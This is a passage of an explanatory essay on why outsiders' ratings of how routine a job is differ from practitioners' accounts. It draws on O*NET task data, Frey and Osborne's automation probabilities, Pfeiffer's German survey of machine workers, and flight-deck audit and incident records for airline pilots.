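# Why Outsiders and Practitioners Disagree About How Routine a Job Is

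## What "routine" means and three ways to measure it

Forecasts of which jobs machines will take over usually start from a rating of how routine each job is. Most raters are outsiders, who judge a job without doing it. They include economists, AI researchers, official job analysts and, lately, language models. Practitioners, the people who do the job, often describe it as much less routine than its rating. If they are right, forecasts based on these ratings may predict that machines will replace people sooner than they will.

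A facilities manager runs a building or a group of buildings. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes the job through task statements, each a one-sentence description of a work activity. One is "Plan, administer, and control budgets for contracts, equipment, and supplies." In August 2024, O*NET recorded another from people in the job: "Review and approve payroll for employees."

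The manager might describe a day in the same job as follows. (The day is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.) Payroll was due at noon but went out at four. Six timesheets were missing because the cleaning contractor had changed its software. While the manager was on the phone about them, an alarm went off on one of the chillers, and the manager worked through the checklist taped to the plant-room door. A supplier then raised its prices halfway through a contract, which pushed equipment spending over budget.

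Both descriptions are accurate. The statements list the purposes of the work, while the manager describes the obstacles. Engineers call such obstacles off-nominal cases, or exceptions, meaning departures from the normal course of the work, such as a fault, a missing document or an unusual customer. Whether a job with many exceptions is still routine depends first on what "routine" means.

### Routine, repetitive, predictable

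Economists mostly take their definition of "routine" from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) later defined a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. In the 2003 paper, a task is routine if a machine can accomplish it by "following explicit programmed rules" that state what the machine will do "at each contingency". Its example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove whatever pattern a deck of punched cards specified. If nobody can write such rules down, the task is nonroutine, however easy people find it. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were both nonroutine in 2003, because people do these things without being able to explain how.

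The definition mattered because of the economic model attached to it. Autor and colleagues wrote output as

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. Computer capital and routine labour simply add together, so a computer can replace a routine worker exactly, and the routine wage has to follow the price of computing down. Nonroutine labour multiplies the rest, so it gains when computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls by 1 percent, the routine wage falls by 1 percent and the nonroutine wage rises relative to it by 1/β percent, which is 2 percent when β is one half. For the facilities manager, a great deal hangs on where the exceptions go in this equation. If chasing timesheets belongs in L_N, cheap computers make the manager more valuable.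 If it belongs in L_R, they do the opposite.

"Routine" also has an everyday sense, which is roughly "repetitive", and people use it for "predictable" as well. The three properties often occur together. They need not:

| Piece of work | Can explicit rules specify it? | Repetitive? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running payroll from complete timesheets | yes | yes | yes |
| Answering a chiller alarm from a checklist | yes | no | no |
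| Closing the annual accounts by a fixed procedure | yes | no | yes |
| Reading handwritten cheques all day | not in 2003 | yes | yes |
| Calming a tenant whose flat has flooded | no | no | no |

The alarm row shows how the same task can be routine in one sense and not in another. Nobody knows when an alarm will go off, and a manager who had three in a week could fairly say the week was far from routine. An economist could also be right to call the response routine, because the checklist is a set of explicit rules. Some disagreements between outsiders and practitioners are like this, and they disappear once each side says which sense it means.

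Economists have mixed up the senses too. The abstract of an earlier working-paper version by Autor and colleagues glossed "routine" as "repetitive", but the 2003 abstract did not. Even so, the 2003 text included a remark that "repetitive, predictable tasks are readily automated". It also listed "responding to discrepancies" among the problem-solving tasks for which computers raise demand, although a discrepancy that a checklist can settle should be routine by the paper's own definition. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), an account of a talk by Autor, described routine tasks as those that "follow clear, repetitive rules", which mixes two of the senses.

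Different meanings of "routine" do not explain all of the disagreement, though. Under the 2003 definition, work is routine only if rules cover every contingency, and the checklist on the plant-room door covers only the alarms that somebody foresaw. A practitioner whose job keeps producing cases that no checklist covers is right to call it nonroutine, in the economists' sense as well as the ordinary one.

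Machines are also no longer limited to tasks that can be described by explicit rules. Autor and colleagues wrote that the need for programmed instructions was a binding constraint "at present", and noted that neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, had so far played little part. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the later literature and observed that tasks once rated nonroutine have become steadily easier to automate. A practitioner can therefore show that a job is nonroutine without showing that it is safe from machines.

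### How the ratings get made

No official database records whether explicit rules could specify a task, so researchers use proxies. Autor and colleagues took their proxies from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor, for which government examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales. They measured routine cognitive work by adaptability to work with set limits, tolerances or standards, and routine manual work by finger dexterity. Neither scale quite measures what they had defined as routine. For example, an instrument maker who works to fine tolerances on one-off orders would presumably score high on both.

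The stand-ins still helped predict computer use. Across 140 industries, those with more routine work in 1960 used computers more by 1997. An industry whose share of routine tasks was 10 percentage points higher tended to rank about 19 points higher in computer use. This was a success for outside rating, and the theory had predicted it before the test. But the relationship was loose, since the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries. The result also concerns whole industries, and a rating can sort those tolerably well while being badly wrong about a particular job.

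Today most ratings start from O*NET. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 prominent studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used its data. According to the National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010), the developers of the O*NET prototype took 80 occupational units and extracted between 7 and 30 critical tasks for each from the old Dictionary. They then asked people in those jobs to rate the tasks and write in any that were missing. Van Iddekinge, Tsacoumis and Donsbach (2002), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Occupational Task Statements*, developed a standard procedure for choosing the critical tasks and handling the write-ins. Workers now receive a list of task statements for their occupation and mark whether each task is relevant to their job and, if so, how often they do it and how important it is.

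The statements describing a job therefore come largely from practitioners. Outsiders then read them and judge what a machine could do with each one. But several features of the process tend to keep exceptions off the list before any outsider sees it.

The most important is probably the threshold. O*NET's *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 statements, roughly twenty per occupation, and O*NET classes a task as "core" only if at least 67 percent of respondents find it relevant and they rate its importance at 3 or more out of 5 on average. If an occupation has forty kinds of trouble and each worker regularly deals with eight, which differ from one workplace to the next, then on average only a fifth of respondents would mark any given kind as relevant. None would come near 67 percent, so the core list would leave out all forty, even though every worker handles eight of them. O*NET keeps statements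 that miss the threshold and labels them "supplemental", but this only helps if the trouble was on the questionnaire.

O*NET's samples are also small. In its 2024 survey plan, it aimed for 20 completed responses per questionnaire in each occupation and considered stopping at 15. When workers are hard to find, it surveys occupation experts, who need a year's work in the job, five years as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and some contact with the job in the previous six months. O*NET's stated aim is to tell occupations apart. It does not promise to capture every subtle difference between jobs in different industries, and could hardly do so with about 900 occupations representing more than 57,000 jobs. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, also criticize its infrequent updates and use 155 million job advertisements instead. Advertisements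 are more current, but employers writing them have even less reason to dwell on what goes wrong in the job.

Exceptions can enter the survey through workers' write-ins. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how reviewers, aided by language software, turn these suggestions into new statements for later surveys. An entry for fitness trainers in O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* file, dated August 2025, describes something they were surely doing long before then: "Adjust workout programs and provide variations to address injuries or muscle soreness."

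Most task statements, however, cover exceptions without mentioning them. "Review and approve payroll for employees" applies to a month when every timesheet arrives and also to one when six are missing. An outsider who reads it will naturally picture the month when every timesheet arrives.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Ergonomists, who study how people and their work fit together, have had names for this gap for decades. In *L'Analyse du travail* (1955), the psychologists André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge wrote that an analyst of work should ask separately what there is to do and how the workers do it. French-speaking ergonomists went on to distinguish prescribed work from real work. The English terms "work as imagined" and "work as done" became common much later through safety research, especially Erik Hollnagel's.

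Work as imagined is the job as managers, designers and procedure writers picture it. Work as done is what happens once a part is missing or two instructions conflict. On this view, the two differ because a procedure has to leave things out to be usable, and workers fill the gaps with small adjustments. The difference doesn't imply bad management or disobedient staff. When workers succeed, they seem to have followed the procedure exactly, so the people who wrote it don't learn about the adjustments.

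Practitioners also imagine the work when they fill in a questionnaire about a typical week, although they have better information than outsiders do. Asking them therefore cannot settle the disagreement by itself, and a record made while the work is happening helps.

### What scores, surveys and logs can measure

Outsiders rely mainly on **exposure scores**, which estimate how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. These scores do not forecast job loss. Stanford HAI reports Autor's example of proofreaders, whose wages rose and whose numbers fell as software took over the simpler parts of the job, while taxi drivers, also exposed, saw stagnant wages and much higher employment. **Automatability** is a narrower idea, whether a machine could do the task itself. Many studies judge this "in principle", leaving cost and regulation aside. *Does automation replace experts or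 augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) reproduces a page by Eloundou and colleagues, whose exposure scores are the best known of the current kind. On that page, an early GPT-4 model estimated that language models with added software could do some component of more than 71 percent of tasks, but could fully automate only 1.86 percent without human oversight. Both figures are out of date, but the gap between them shows why it matters which measure a headline reports.

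Only scores put every occupation on one scale, but the raters have only the task statement to go on. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that their human raters lacked diverse occupational experience, which limited their understanding of the tasks and workflows. Putka and colleagues say more generally that people who know a job seldom know what AI can do, and vice versa. Averaging many raters' scores removes individual quirks but not the gaps in knowledge that the raters share. Putka and colleagues also doubt that a job is the sum of its tasks, and HumRRO, the research organisation where two of the three work, lists adaptive performance (coping with change) among the things that task-based studies tend to neglect. Scores also differ from one another. Epoch AI compared several and found "remarkably little agreement", so at most some of them can be right.

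**Practitioner surveys** can capture what the statements leave out, if they ask about it. They depend on memory, and people remember bad days more easily than uneventful ones. Respondents may also have a stake in the answer when the subject is whether a machine could replace them. Even neutral questions can be hard to answer. A working group that reviewed the prototype O*NET questionnaires found that respondents struggled with some of the judgements, and that the questionnaires did not specify whether to describe the job as it was in the past, as it is now, or as it would be in the future. And a worker who correctly reports a great deal of variety may not know whether a current AI system could handle it.

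**Incident logs** are records of faults, interventions or near misses that people make during the work or soon afterwards. They do not rely on anyone's picture of a typical week, which makes them the best check on the other two measures. However, they undercount exceptions, because an event is logged only if someone notices it, thinks it worth writing down, finds the time, and does not fear the consequences. Small problems that a worker fixes in two minutes will mostly go unrecorded, as will embarrassing ones.

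Logs also omit the cases that went smoothly. Thirty faults in a year could mean one job in forty or one in forty thousand, so a reader who has only the log will think the work is more eventful than it is. But some cases went smoothly because a worker saw trouble coming and headed it off, which the log also omits. That makes the work look less eventful than it is, and without a count of all the cases, we can't tell which error is larger.

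### Three questions for every case

People arguing about how routine a job is tend to go straight from "my work is full of surprises" to "a machine could not do it", or from "the task list looks simple" to "a machine will soon do it". Both inferences skip steps that need different evidence, so there are three questions to answer about each job in the cases that follow.

Logs and careful surveys can settle whether a job contains exceptions that outside ratings leave out, and whether those exceptions take up enough of the work to matter. Practitioners are the natural authorities on both questions.

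Practitioners have much less authority on whether that variety is hard for a machine. A case that surprises a worker may be easy for software, as with the alarm and its checklist, and systems that learn from examples may handle cases for which nobody wrote a rule. The best evidence comes from testing a machine on the exceptions themselves, because a good average over all cases can hide failures on the few that matter.

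Another measure is whether handling the exceptions requires the people who do the job now. Even if the exceptions are real and machines fail on them, an employer might send them to a small team of specialists or someone working remotely, or change the surroundings so that they stop happening. Autor and colleagues cite the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's point that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. They also give the example of the cash machine, which took over much of the bank teller's work although it could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation while counting out the money.

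## German machine operators: high automation scores and daily surprises

In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 0.98 probability that computers could take over the jobs of Americans who set up and run milling machines. Five years later, the German sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer used a survey of 17,479 workers to argue that people in such seemingly routine jobs deal with surprises all the time. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what computers could do and the second is about how often workers face surprises.

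### From 70 labels to 47 percent

The claim that 47 percent of American jobs are at risk of automation comes from Frey and Osborne's paper, *The Future of Employment*. Coelli and Borland (2019) divide the paper's method into four stages in *Behind the headline number*.

Early in 2013, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers held a workshop in Oxford, where they used O*NET's task statements and job descriptions to label 70 occupations 1 or 0. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about. A 1 meant that state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job, assuming that plenty of relevant data existed and that employers could simplify some tasks first. They gave 37 of the 70 a 1.

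The second stage was to find out what set the 1s apart. Frey and Osborne thought that machines still struggled with three kinds of work: perceiving and handling irregular objects, being creative, and dealing with people. They picked nine O*NET ratings to stand for these: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work spaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others. They then fitted a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that estimates the label of one job from the labels of jobs with similar ratings. It assigns each job a number f and converts it into a probability:

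P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A job that resembles those labelled 1 has a high f, and an f of about 3.9 gives the milling setters' probability of 0.98. A job unlike any in the labelled set has an f near 0, which gives a probability of 0.5.

To check their model, Frey and Osborne hid half of the labels, predicted them from the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one job labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model ranked the pair correctly about 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that the labels followed a pattern but no evidence that they were right, since a model can learn consistent mistakes just as easily.

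In the third stage they ran the model on all 702 occupations, including the original 70, so that its estimates could replace the workshop's labels. The workshop had labelled waiters 0, but the model put them at 0.94. Osborne and Frey (2018) argue in *Automation and the future of work* that the restaurant chain Eatsa, which later opened without waiters, proved the model right. But Eatsa eliminated table service rather than automating it.

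Finally, Frey and Osborne called every occupation with an automation probability of 0.7 or more "high risk" and added up the people who worked in them in 2010. These occupations made up 47 percent of about 138 million jobs, or some 65 million. They described these jobs as potentially automatable over perhaps a decade or two, but did not estimate how many would actually disappear. Pfeiffer and Suphan (2015), in *Erfahrung oder Routine?* ("Experience or Routine?"), complained that such caveats hardly ever reached the public.

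### How milling-machine setters got 0.98

Nobody at the workshop labelled milling-machine setters. Their score came entirely from the model, as did most of the scores for the jobs around them:

| Job in or near a metalworking shop | Probability | Workshop label |
|---|---|---|
| Milling and planing machine setters, operators and tenders | 0.98 | none |
| Computer-controlled machine tool operators | 0.86 | 1 |
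| Lathe and turning machine setters, operators and tenders | 0.84 | none |
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 0.67 | none |
| Machinists | 0.65 | none |
| Programmers of computer-controlled machine tools | 0.36 | none |
| Supervisors of production workers | 0.016 | none |

Setting up a lathe and setting up a milling machine are similar jobs, so the gap between their scores of 0.84 and 0.98 probably comes more from noise in the nine ratings than from differences in the work. Both count as high risk. Mechanics who repair the same machines fall just below the high-risk threshold, so they don't count towards the 47 percent.

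The setters scored high for automation risk mostly because their work lacked creative and social demands. On a scale of 0 to 100, high-risk occupations averaged 32 for originality and 37 for social perceptiveness, while low-risk ones averaged 51 for both. High-risk occupations required more manual dexterity, averaging 36 against 22. Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as an obstacle to automation, but it seems to have given little protection to the jobs that needed it.

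None of Frey and Osborne's nine ratings measures how often something goes wrong or how hard it is to work out why, so a setter who diagnoses faults all day would have got no credit for it. The closest is the rating for cramped work spaces, which they treated as a sign of unstructured work. O*NET does rate complex problem-solving, which Coelli and Borland mention among the alternatives Frey and Osborne could have used.

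The official category is also a problem because it groups together people who set up a machine, people who run it and people who only tend it. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The ‘Future of Employment’ on the Shop Floor*, calls the resulting estimate "surprisingly, if not absurdly high", and argues that even a nearly self-steering production system would still need a setter, although it might need fewer operators. If so, a single score for the category will be wrong for some of these workers.

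Coelli and Borland also object to the workshop's assumption that the data would be available, because getting the information is a large part of the work in many jobs. They mainly have in mind professional jobs such as accounting, which the workshop labelled 1 although it includes interviewing a client's staff. The objection seems to apply at least as well to setters. When parts start coming out slightly too large, someone has to find out whether the cause is a worn tool, a warm workshop or a bad batch of metal, and there may be no data on the cause until they look.

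Frey and Osborne took faults into account. They expected cheap sensors and anomaly-detection software to take over much of the monitoring of equipment, but they listed a robot's recovery from its own mistakes, such as dropping an object, among the unsolved problems. They also argued that computers could now do nonroutine work, except where it ran into one of their three obstacles. Pfeiffer's paper is a little unfair in treating them as having assumed that machine work is routine, and showing that a setter's day is full of surprises does not refute their score.

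### One worker, eight robots

Some of Pfeiffer's evidence for these surprises comes from factory visits. At a highly automated assembly line in a German car plant, each worker supervised eight robots and stepped in 20 to 30 times on a normal day, sometimes because a robot had already gone wrong but more often to prevent a problem. Workers needed to know about robot programming, welding, the production stages before and after their own, the causes of earlier stoppages, and how the materials behaved when the temperature changed.

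A task statement such as "monitor robots" would not mention these daily surprises, and few of them would be recorded in an incident log. *Robots, Industry 4.0 and humans* (Pfeiffer, 2016) reports similar findings from 62 interviews at five assembly plants. Even core assembly tasks had nonroutine parts, and workers had to coordinate with one another to keep materials flowing.

Pfeiffer reports how often workers stepped in but not for how long, so the exception share, the part of total working time that exceptions take up, could be large or small. In an eight-hour shift, 20 to 30 interventions means one every 16 to 24 minutes. They would fill between a fifth and a third of the shift if each took five minutes, but about a twentieth if each took one minute.

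These workers had a varied job because robots had taken over the repetitive part, and one person could now look after eight robots. Pfeiffer accepts that human labour in such plants is shrinking in quantity, but writes that it is becoming more important to keeping production going. So the workers who remain can truthfully report that their work is full of exceptions even as their number falls.

### Turning surprises into an index

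A few plants cannot show how common such work is, so Pfeiffer turned to a survey that two German federal institutes have repeated since 1979 and that covered about 20,000 employees in 2012. Pfeiffer combined 18 of its questions about what makes experience necessary into a "labouring capacity" index that runs from 0 to 1, instead of classifying tasks as routine or nonroutine from the outside.

Three of the questions are about complexity, meaning how often the worker has to solve problems and make decisions, alone or with others. Seven are about unpredictability, such as working under time pressure, preventing problems, or having to act without enough information or skill when a mistake could be costly. Another seven are about changes in equipment, materials or the organisation of work over the previous two years.

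The eighteenth question gives a multiplier, also between 0 and 1, for how much of the job people have to learn by doing it. A worker whose job takes long training within the firm keeps most of their score from the other questions, while one whose job takes hardly any ends up at 0, however eventful the job is. Pfeiffer reasons that people learn to handle complex and unpredictable work on the job and not from manuals, so long training suggests that a job involves such work.

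On this index, 74 percent of workers scored above 0.5, the midpoint. Most machine-related occupations averaged between 0.5 and 0.63, including many that Frey and Osborne had given automation probabilities of 0.9 or more. Machine feeders, who load and unload machines, and production workers without a specific trade averaged below 0.5. At the high end, 34 mechatronics workers, who look after combined mechanical and electronic systems, averaged 0.71.

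Technicians and master craftsmen averaged 0.64, slightly more than people with degrees, at 0.61. People with a vocational certificate averaged 0.54 and people with no qualification 0.38. Pfeiffer takes this as a sign that Germany's apprenticeship system prepares workers for unpredictable jobs. If so, the results may not carry over to American machine operators, whom Frey and Osborne scored.

### How much weight the index can bear

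The 74 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because scoring above the midpoint reveals little about a job. About 17 percent of workers scored exactly 0 and only another 9 percent scored between 0 and 0.5, so nine out of ten workers who scored above 0 also passed the midpoint. Machine occupations, at 0.5 to 0.63, are close to the German workforce's average of 0.56. Their scores still conflict with Frey and Osborne, who put them near the top for automation, but they show only that these jobs are about as varied as the average job, not that they aren't routine.

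The total also depends on how researchers build the index. An earlier version by Pfeiffer and Suphan, using the same survey, put 71.2 percent of workers above the midpoint and 19.7 percent at zero. Industrial mechanics and toolmakers scored 0.622 on it, and managing directors and business consultants scored 0.662. Mechanics may really face nearly as much complexity and change as executives, or the questions may be too coarse to tell the two apart.

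Some of the scoring choices are odd. Pfeiffer counted a change at work only if the worker's stress had also risen, reasoning that stress shows it has become harder to gain experience. A worker who adapts easily to a new machine therefore scores lower than one who finds it a strain, and understaffing could raise a score as easily as complexity. A factory that is replacing people with robots would presumably also score high on change, which would be a problem for an index meant to cast doubt on automation forecasts.

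The multiplier creates the opposite problem at the bottom of the scale. A machine feeder who clears twenty different kinds of jam in a day, but learned how in an afternoon, scores near zero. Pfeiffer says a zero means that a job needs much less experience than others, not that it needs none. But machine feeders' low scores partly reflect their short training, so the scores do not prove that nothing unexpected happens in their work.

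These findings are all self-reported, which makes comparisons between occupations doubtful. A toolmaker and a consultant may mean different things by "often".

The index supports practitioners' view that the work is varied, but its most important limit is that no survey question covered whether a machine could have dealt with the surprises. Pfeiffer states openly that the aim was "not to predict the probability of automation" but to show the limits of such forecasts, and that whether robots or algorithms will take over this work "is not a question of routine". The paper's subtitle nevertheless describes production jobs as "less susceptible to computerization than assumed", which goes further than the index can support.

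### Two people with the same job title

The German results raise another problem for Frey and Osborne, who assign a single probability to everyone in an occupation. In production planning and monitoring, where the index averaged 0.67 across 272 workers, the standard deviation was 0.228. If the scores were roughly normal, about a third of these workers would fall below 0.44 or above 0.90. Some of that spread is surely noise in people's answers, but it is hard to believe that all of it is.

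Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, tried to allow for such differences by using PIAAC, an international survey in which adults report what they do at work. They assigned Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American respondents. Since the survey recorded only broad occupations, each person matched several probabilities. They estimated how the probabilities related to people's tasks and characteristics, gave more weight to whichever match was closest to the estimate, and repeated this until the weights settled. The resulting equation gave each worker an individual probability, and they applied it to workers in 20 other countries.

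The estimated share of American jobs with at least a 70 percent probability of automation fell from 47 percent to 9. The figure was 12 percent for Germany and averaged 9 percent across the 21 countries. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's explanation is that people in supposedly automatable occupations also do things that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a probability of 0.98, but in another American survey only 24 percent of them could do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a probability of 0.92, but only 4 percent could do their job that way.

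Replacing an outsider's description with workers' own accounts cut the number of threatened jobs by four-fifths, but this supports practitioners less than it appears to, because Arntz and colleagues collected no new judgements about what machines could do. Every probability is still based on the 70 labels from the Oxford workshop. Their task data also include little about faults or surprises, and mostly cover things like selling, influencing people and working with one's hands. Face-to-face contact may not protect a job for long. A clerk who has to ask a colleague for a missing receipt would count as harder to automate, though an employer could remove the need to ask by changing how people submit receipts.

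Osborne and Frey replied in 2018 with several objections. The best is that the equation used workers' sex, age, education and income as well as their tasks, so a taxi driver with a doctorate would come out as safer than one without, although a self-driving car would replace either. They also doubted that tasks vary much within an occupation, saying that a cashier's job is essentially the same everywhere. That may be true of cashiers, but it is harder to maintain for bookkeepers, a quarter of whom work without meetings. More convincingly, they argued that even if jobs do vary, firms can simplify them to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of their employers in rich countries eventually bought tractors.

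A later OECD study left out the demographic variables and got 14 percent, still far below 47. A good part of the remaining gap seems to come from the choice of statistical model. Stephany and Lorenz (2021) had machine learning experts assess jobs for a case study and concluded that this choice explains much of the disagreement between estimates, but that adjusting for workers' tasks or personal characteristics does not.

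Two models can give the same average probability of automation but very different shares of high-risk jobs. Suppose ten jobs have an average probability of 0.5. A model trained on yes-or-no labels tends to push jobs towards the extremes, so it might put five at 0.95 and five at 0.05, which makes half of them high-risk. A model that predicts a percentage might put all ten between 0.4 and 0.6, which makes none of them high-risk. In the OECD study, the median job had a 48 percent probability of automation, so many jobs were in the middle, below the 70 percent cutoff for high risk.

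Neither 47 nor 9 percent, then, is good evidence about how many jobs contain exceptions. Later OECD work moved away from labelling whole occupations. For *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, AI experts rated about 100 separate skills and abilities, which the researchers linked to occupations through O*NET. The experts didn't have to imagine an entire job, but the results still depend on O*NET's account of what each job requires.

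### What happened to the jobs

Employment records allow a check that doesn't rely on anyone's description of the work. Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities with changes in American employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018. Since Frey and Osborne had not forecast total job losses, Coelli and Borland asked only whether the probabilities helped explain why some occupations did better than others. After they classified occupations in the older way, as routine or nonroutine and manual or cognitive, the probabilities did not help explain the remaining differences.

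This is evidence against the 0.98 score, but it doesn't give Pfeiffer much support either. The older scheme puts production workers in the "routine manual" group, the label Pfeiffer rejects, and it forecast employment at least as well as the newer scores did. A label can describe a job badly and still help predict what will happen to it. The test also covered only five years of a claim about the next decade or two, and ended before current AI systems arrived.

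For Germany, the best evidence concerns industrial robots, and much of it comes from before 2013. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses administrative records to compare local labour markets that were more and less exposed to robots. More exposed areas lost manufacturing jobs and gained as many in services. The manufacturing losses came to roughly 275,000 jobs between 1994 and 2014, nearly a quarter of the sector's decline. Yet existing factory workers were, if anything, more likely to keep their jobs, because they took over new tasks in the same plants. Machine operators with mid-level qualifications do seem to have earned less in exchange for this security.

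Most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labour force, whom the factories did not hire. Outsiders were therefore right that machines would reduce the number of factory jobs, and practitioners were right that the plants still had a use for their existing workers. The hiring pattern also points to a weakness in any survey of practitioners, including Pfeiffer's. Such surveys reach only people who have the job, and as robots take over the repetitive work, the remaining jobs will tend to be the ones with the most surprises.

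## Airline pilots: what flight and incident records add to the job description

Airline pilots went through the same change as Pfeiffer's robot supervisors, decades earlier. The autopilot took over most of the steady work, and pilots now watch it and step in when they have to. Observers have also recorded pilots' work far more closely than machine setters' work, so there is less need to rely on pilots' own accounts.

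To an outsider, the aircraft seems to fly itself. Before departure the crew load the route into a flight management computer, and soon after take-off one of them sets the autopilot to follow it. In a survey that the New York Times reported in 2015, Boeing 777 pilots said they flew by hand for about seven minutes of a typical flight, and Airbus pilots for about half as long. On an eight-hour flight, seven minutes is about 1.5 percent of the time.

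According to the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), many airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1970s, but few conditions require or allow it, and pilots normally prefer to land by hand. The working group included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), manufacturers, airlines and pilots.

O*NET's task list for airline pilots is more explicit about exceptions than most. It includes steering by autopilot and responding to in-flight emergencies and malfunctions. A rater can learn from it that problems occur, but not how often, or whether the crew usually have a procedure to follow. Someone who has only flown as a passenger would probably guess that problems almost never occur.

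### Observers in the cockpit and reports from the crew

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records the threats the crew meet, the errors they make and how they handle both. A threat here means anything outside the crew's control that makes the flight harder to manage safely, such as a storm, a late change of runway or a fault in the aircraft.

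Observers also write up the flights on which nothing went wrong, so an audit can be used to calculate how often problems occur, which an ordinary incident log cannot. But the crew know they are being watched, and only airlines that agree to an audit get one.

The other record is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of things that went wrong or nearly did. Like other incident logs, it gives a minimum count, not a rate. ASRS staff think its real value is in the narratives, where people explain what happened and why.

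### Where "one flight in five" comes from

The Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed audits, accident reports, incident reports and interviews, and found that observers had noted an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 percent of the audited flights. Writers on aviation safety often restate this finding slightly more broadly, saying that pilots manage a malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. Malfunctions were also a threat in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed, and investigators had named them as a factor in 15 percent of the accidents.

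In a 2006 introduction to the method, Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect counted as a malfunction any fault in the systems, engines, flight controls or automation. They also counted equipment that was already broken at departure, which regulators allow for certain items, if it affected the flight. If the observers behind the 20 percent used the same definition, a failed backup instrument counts the same as an engine fire. The working group wrote that most kinds of failure are well understood, and that backup systems or procedures deal with them. Most of these malfunctions are therefore probably routine in the economists' sense, even though no pilot knows which flight will have one.

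Malfunctions turned up less often in accidents than on normal flights. This may be because crews handle them well, or because most of them are trivial. The two numbers also measure different things, since an observer notes any fault the crew have to deal with, while an accident investigator lists only those that contributed to the accident.

The 20 percent figure has since been restated as a stronger claim. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by a NASA safety team in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, the main union for airline pilots in North America, gives it as the share of normal flights on which pilots "intervene to manage aircraft malfunctions". The team then calculated that pilots had intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. They started from about 629,000 successful flights per accident.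 A fifth of that is about 126,000, and dividing by 0.8 gives about 157,000, so they seem to have assumed that human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents.

The union counts every malfunction as a flight the pilots saved. Some of those flights would have ended safely without any action, and a computer could have handled the problem on others, but the audits don't separate these cases. The union has an interest in the larger claim, and the same web page promotes its "Safety Starts with Two" campaign against smaller crews. The 20 percent figure is more trustworthy because it came from observers, and only one of the working group's three chairs represented the union. The other two came from the FAA and the airlines' trade association.

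The audits also recorded work that a count of malfunctions would miss. An autopilot operates in modes, such as holding an altitude or climbing at a fixed speed, and it can change mode without a command from the pilots. Airlines have crews call out and cross-check mode changes, but the working group found that this did not always prevent confusion. The crews who avoided it worked out beforehand what each mode would do and briefed each other in more detail than the procedures required.

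This is weak evidence about the exception share. If each malfunction took ten minutes of a two-hour flight, malfunctions would fill less than 2 percent of pilots' flying time, but the share of staff needed to handle them might not be small.

### When the checklist fits and when it doesn't

A 1979 study for the US Air Force sorted emergencies by how far anyone can plan for them. In predictable emergencies, the signs are clear and the pilot carries out rehearsed actions. In partly predictable ones, the signs are ambiguous or several faults arrive together, and the pilot has to judge which procedures apply. In the rest, nobody foresaw the fault and no procedure exists, so the pilot has to invent a response.

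Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), of the US Department of Transportation, describe this scheme and give recent examples in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*. They searched ASRS for equipment problems on commercial flights between April 2021 and July 2022 and found 456 records. They discarded 128 with short narratives and went through the rest in random order until they had 20 in which the fault affected, or could have affected, the crew's control of the aircraft.

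Most of the 20 crews found the right checklist and followed it. One crew noticed an engine vibrating during the climb, looked up the procedure, shut the engine down as directed and diverted. The checklists fell short in only a few cases, mostly when several things failed at once.

Working out what was wrong was harder, and about half of the crews struggled with it. On one Boeing 737, the steering guidance on the captain's display kept disappearing and coming back. Then the automatic throttle disconnected, and a light warned of low fuel pressure although the plane had 22,000 pounds of fuel. Neither the handbook nor the airline's maintenance staff had a solution. The crew considered the faulty automation, a night landing among mountains and the length of their working day, and turned back. They had to calculate the landing distance from a chart because the computer would not do it for such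 a heavy aircraft.

Nearly all of the 20 crews failed to fix the fault in the air, and most diverted or turned back. Chandra and colleagues concluded that pilots find it hard to decide when to stop troubleshooting and start planning a diversion. A checklist probably couldn't settle this, since the right time depends on fuel, weather, the nearest runway and how much worse the fault might get.

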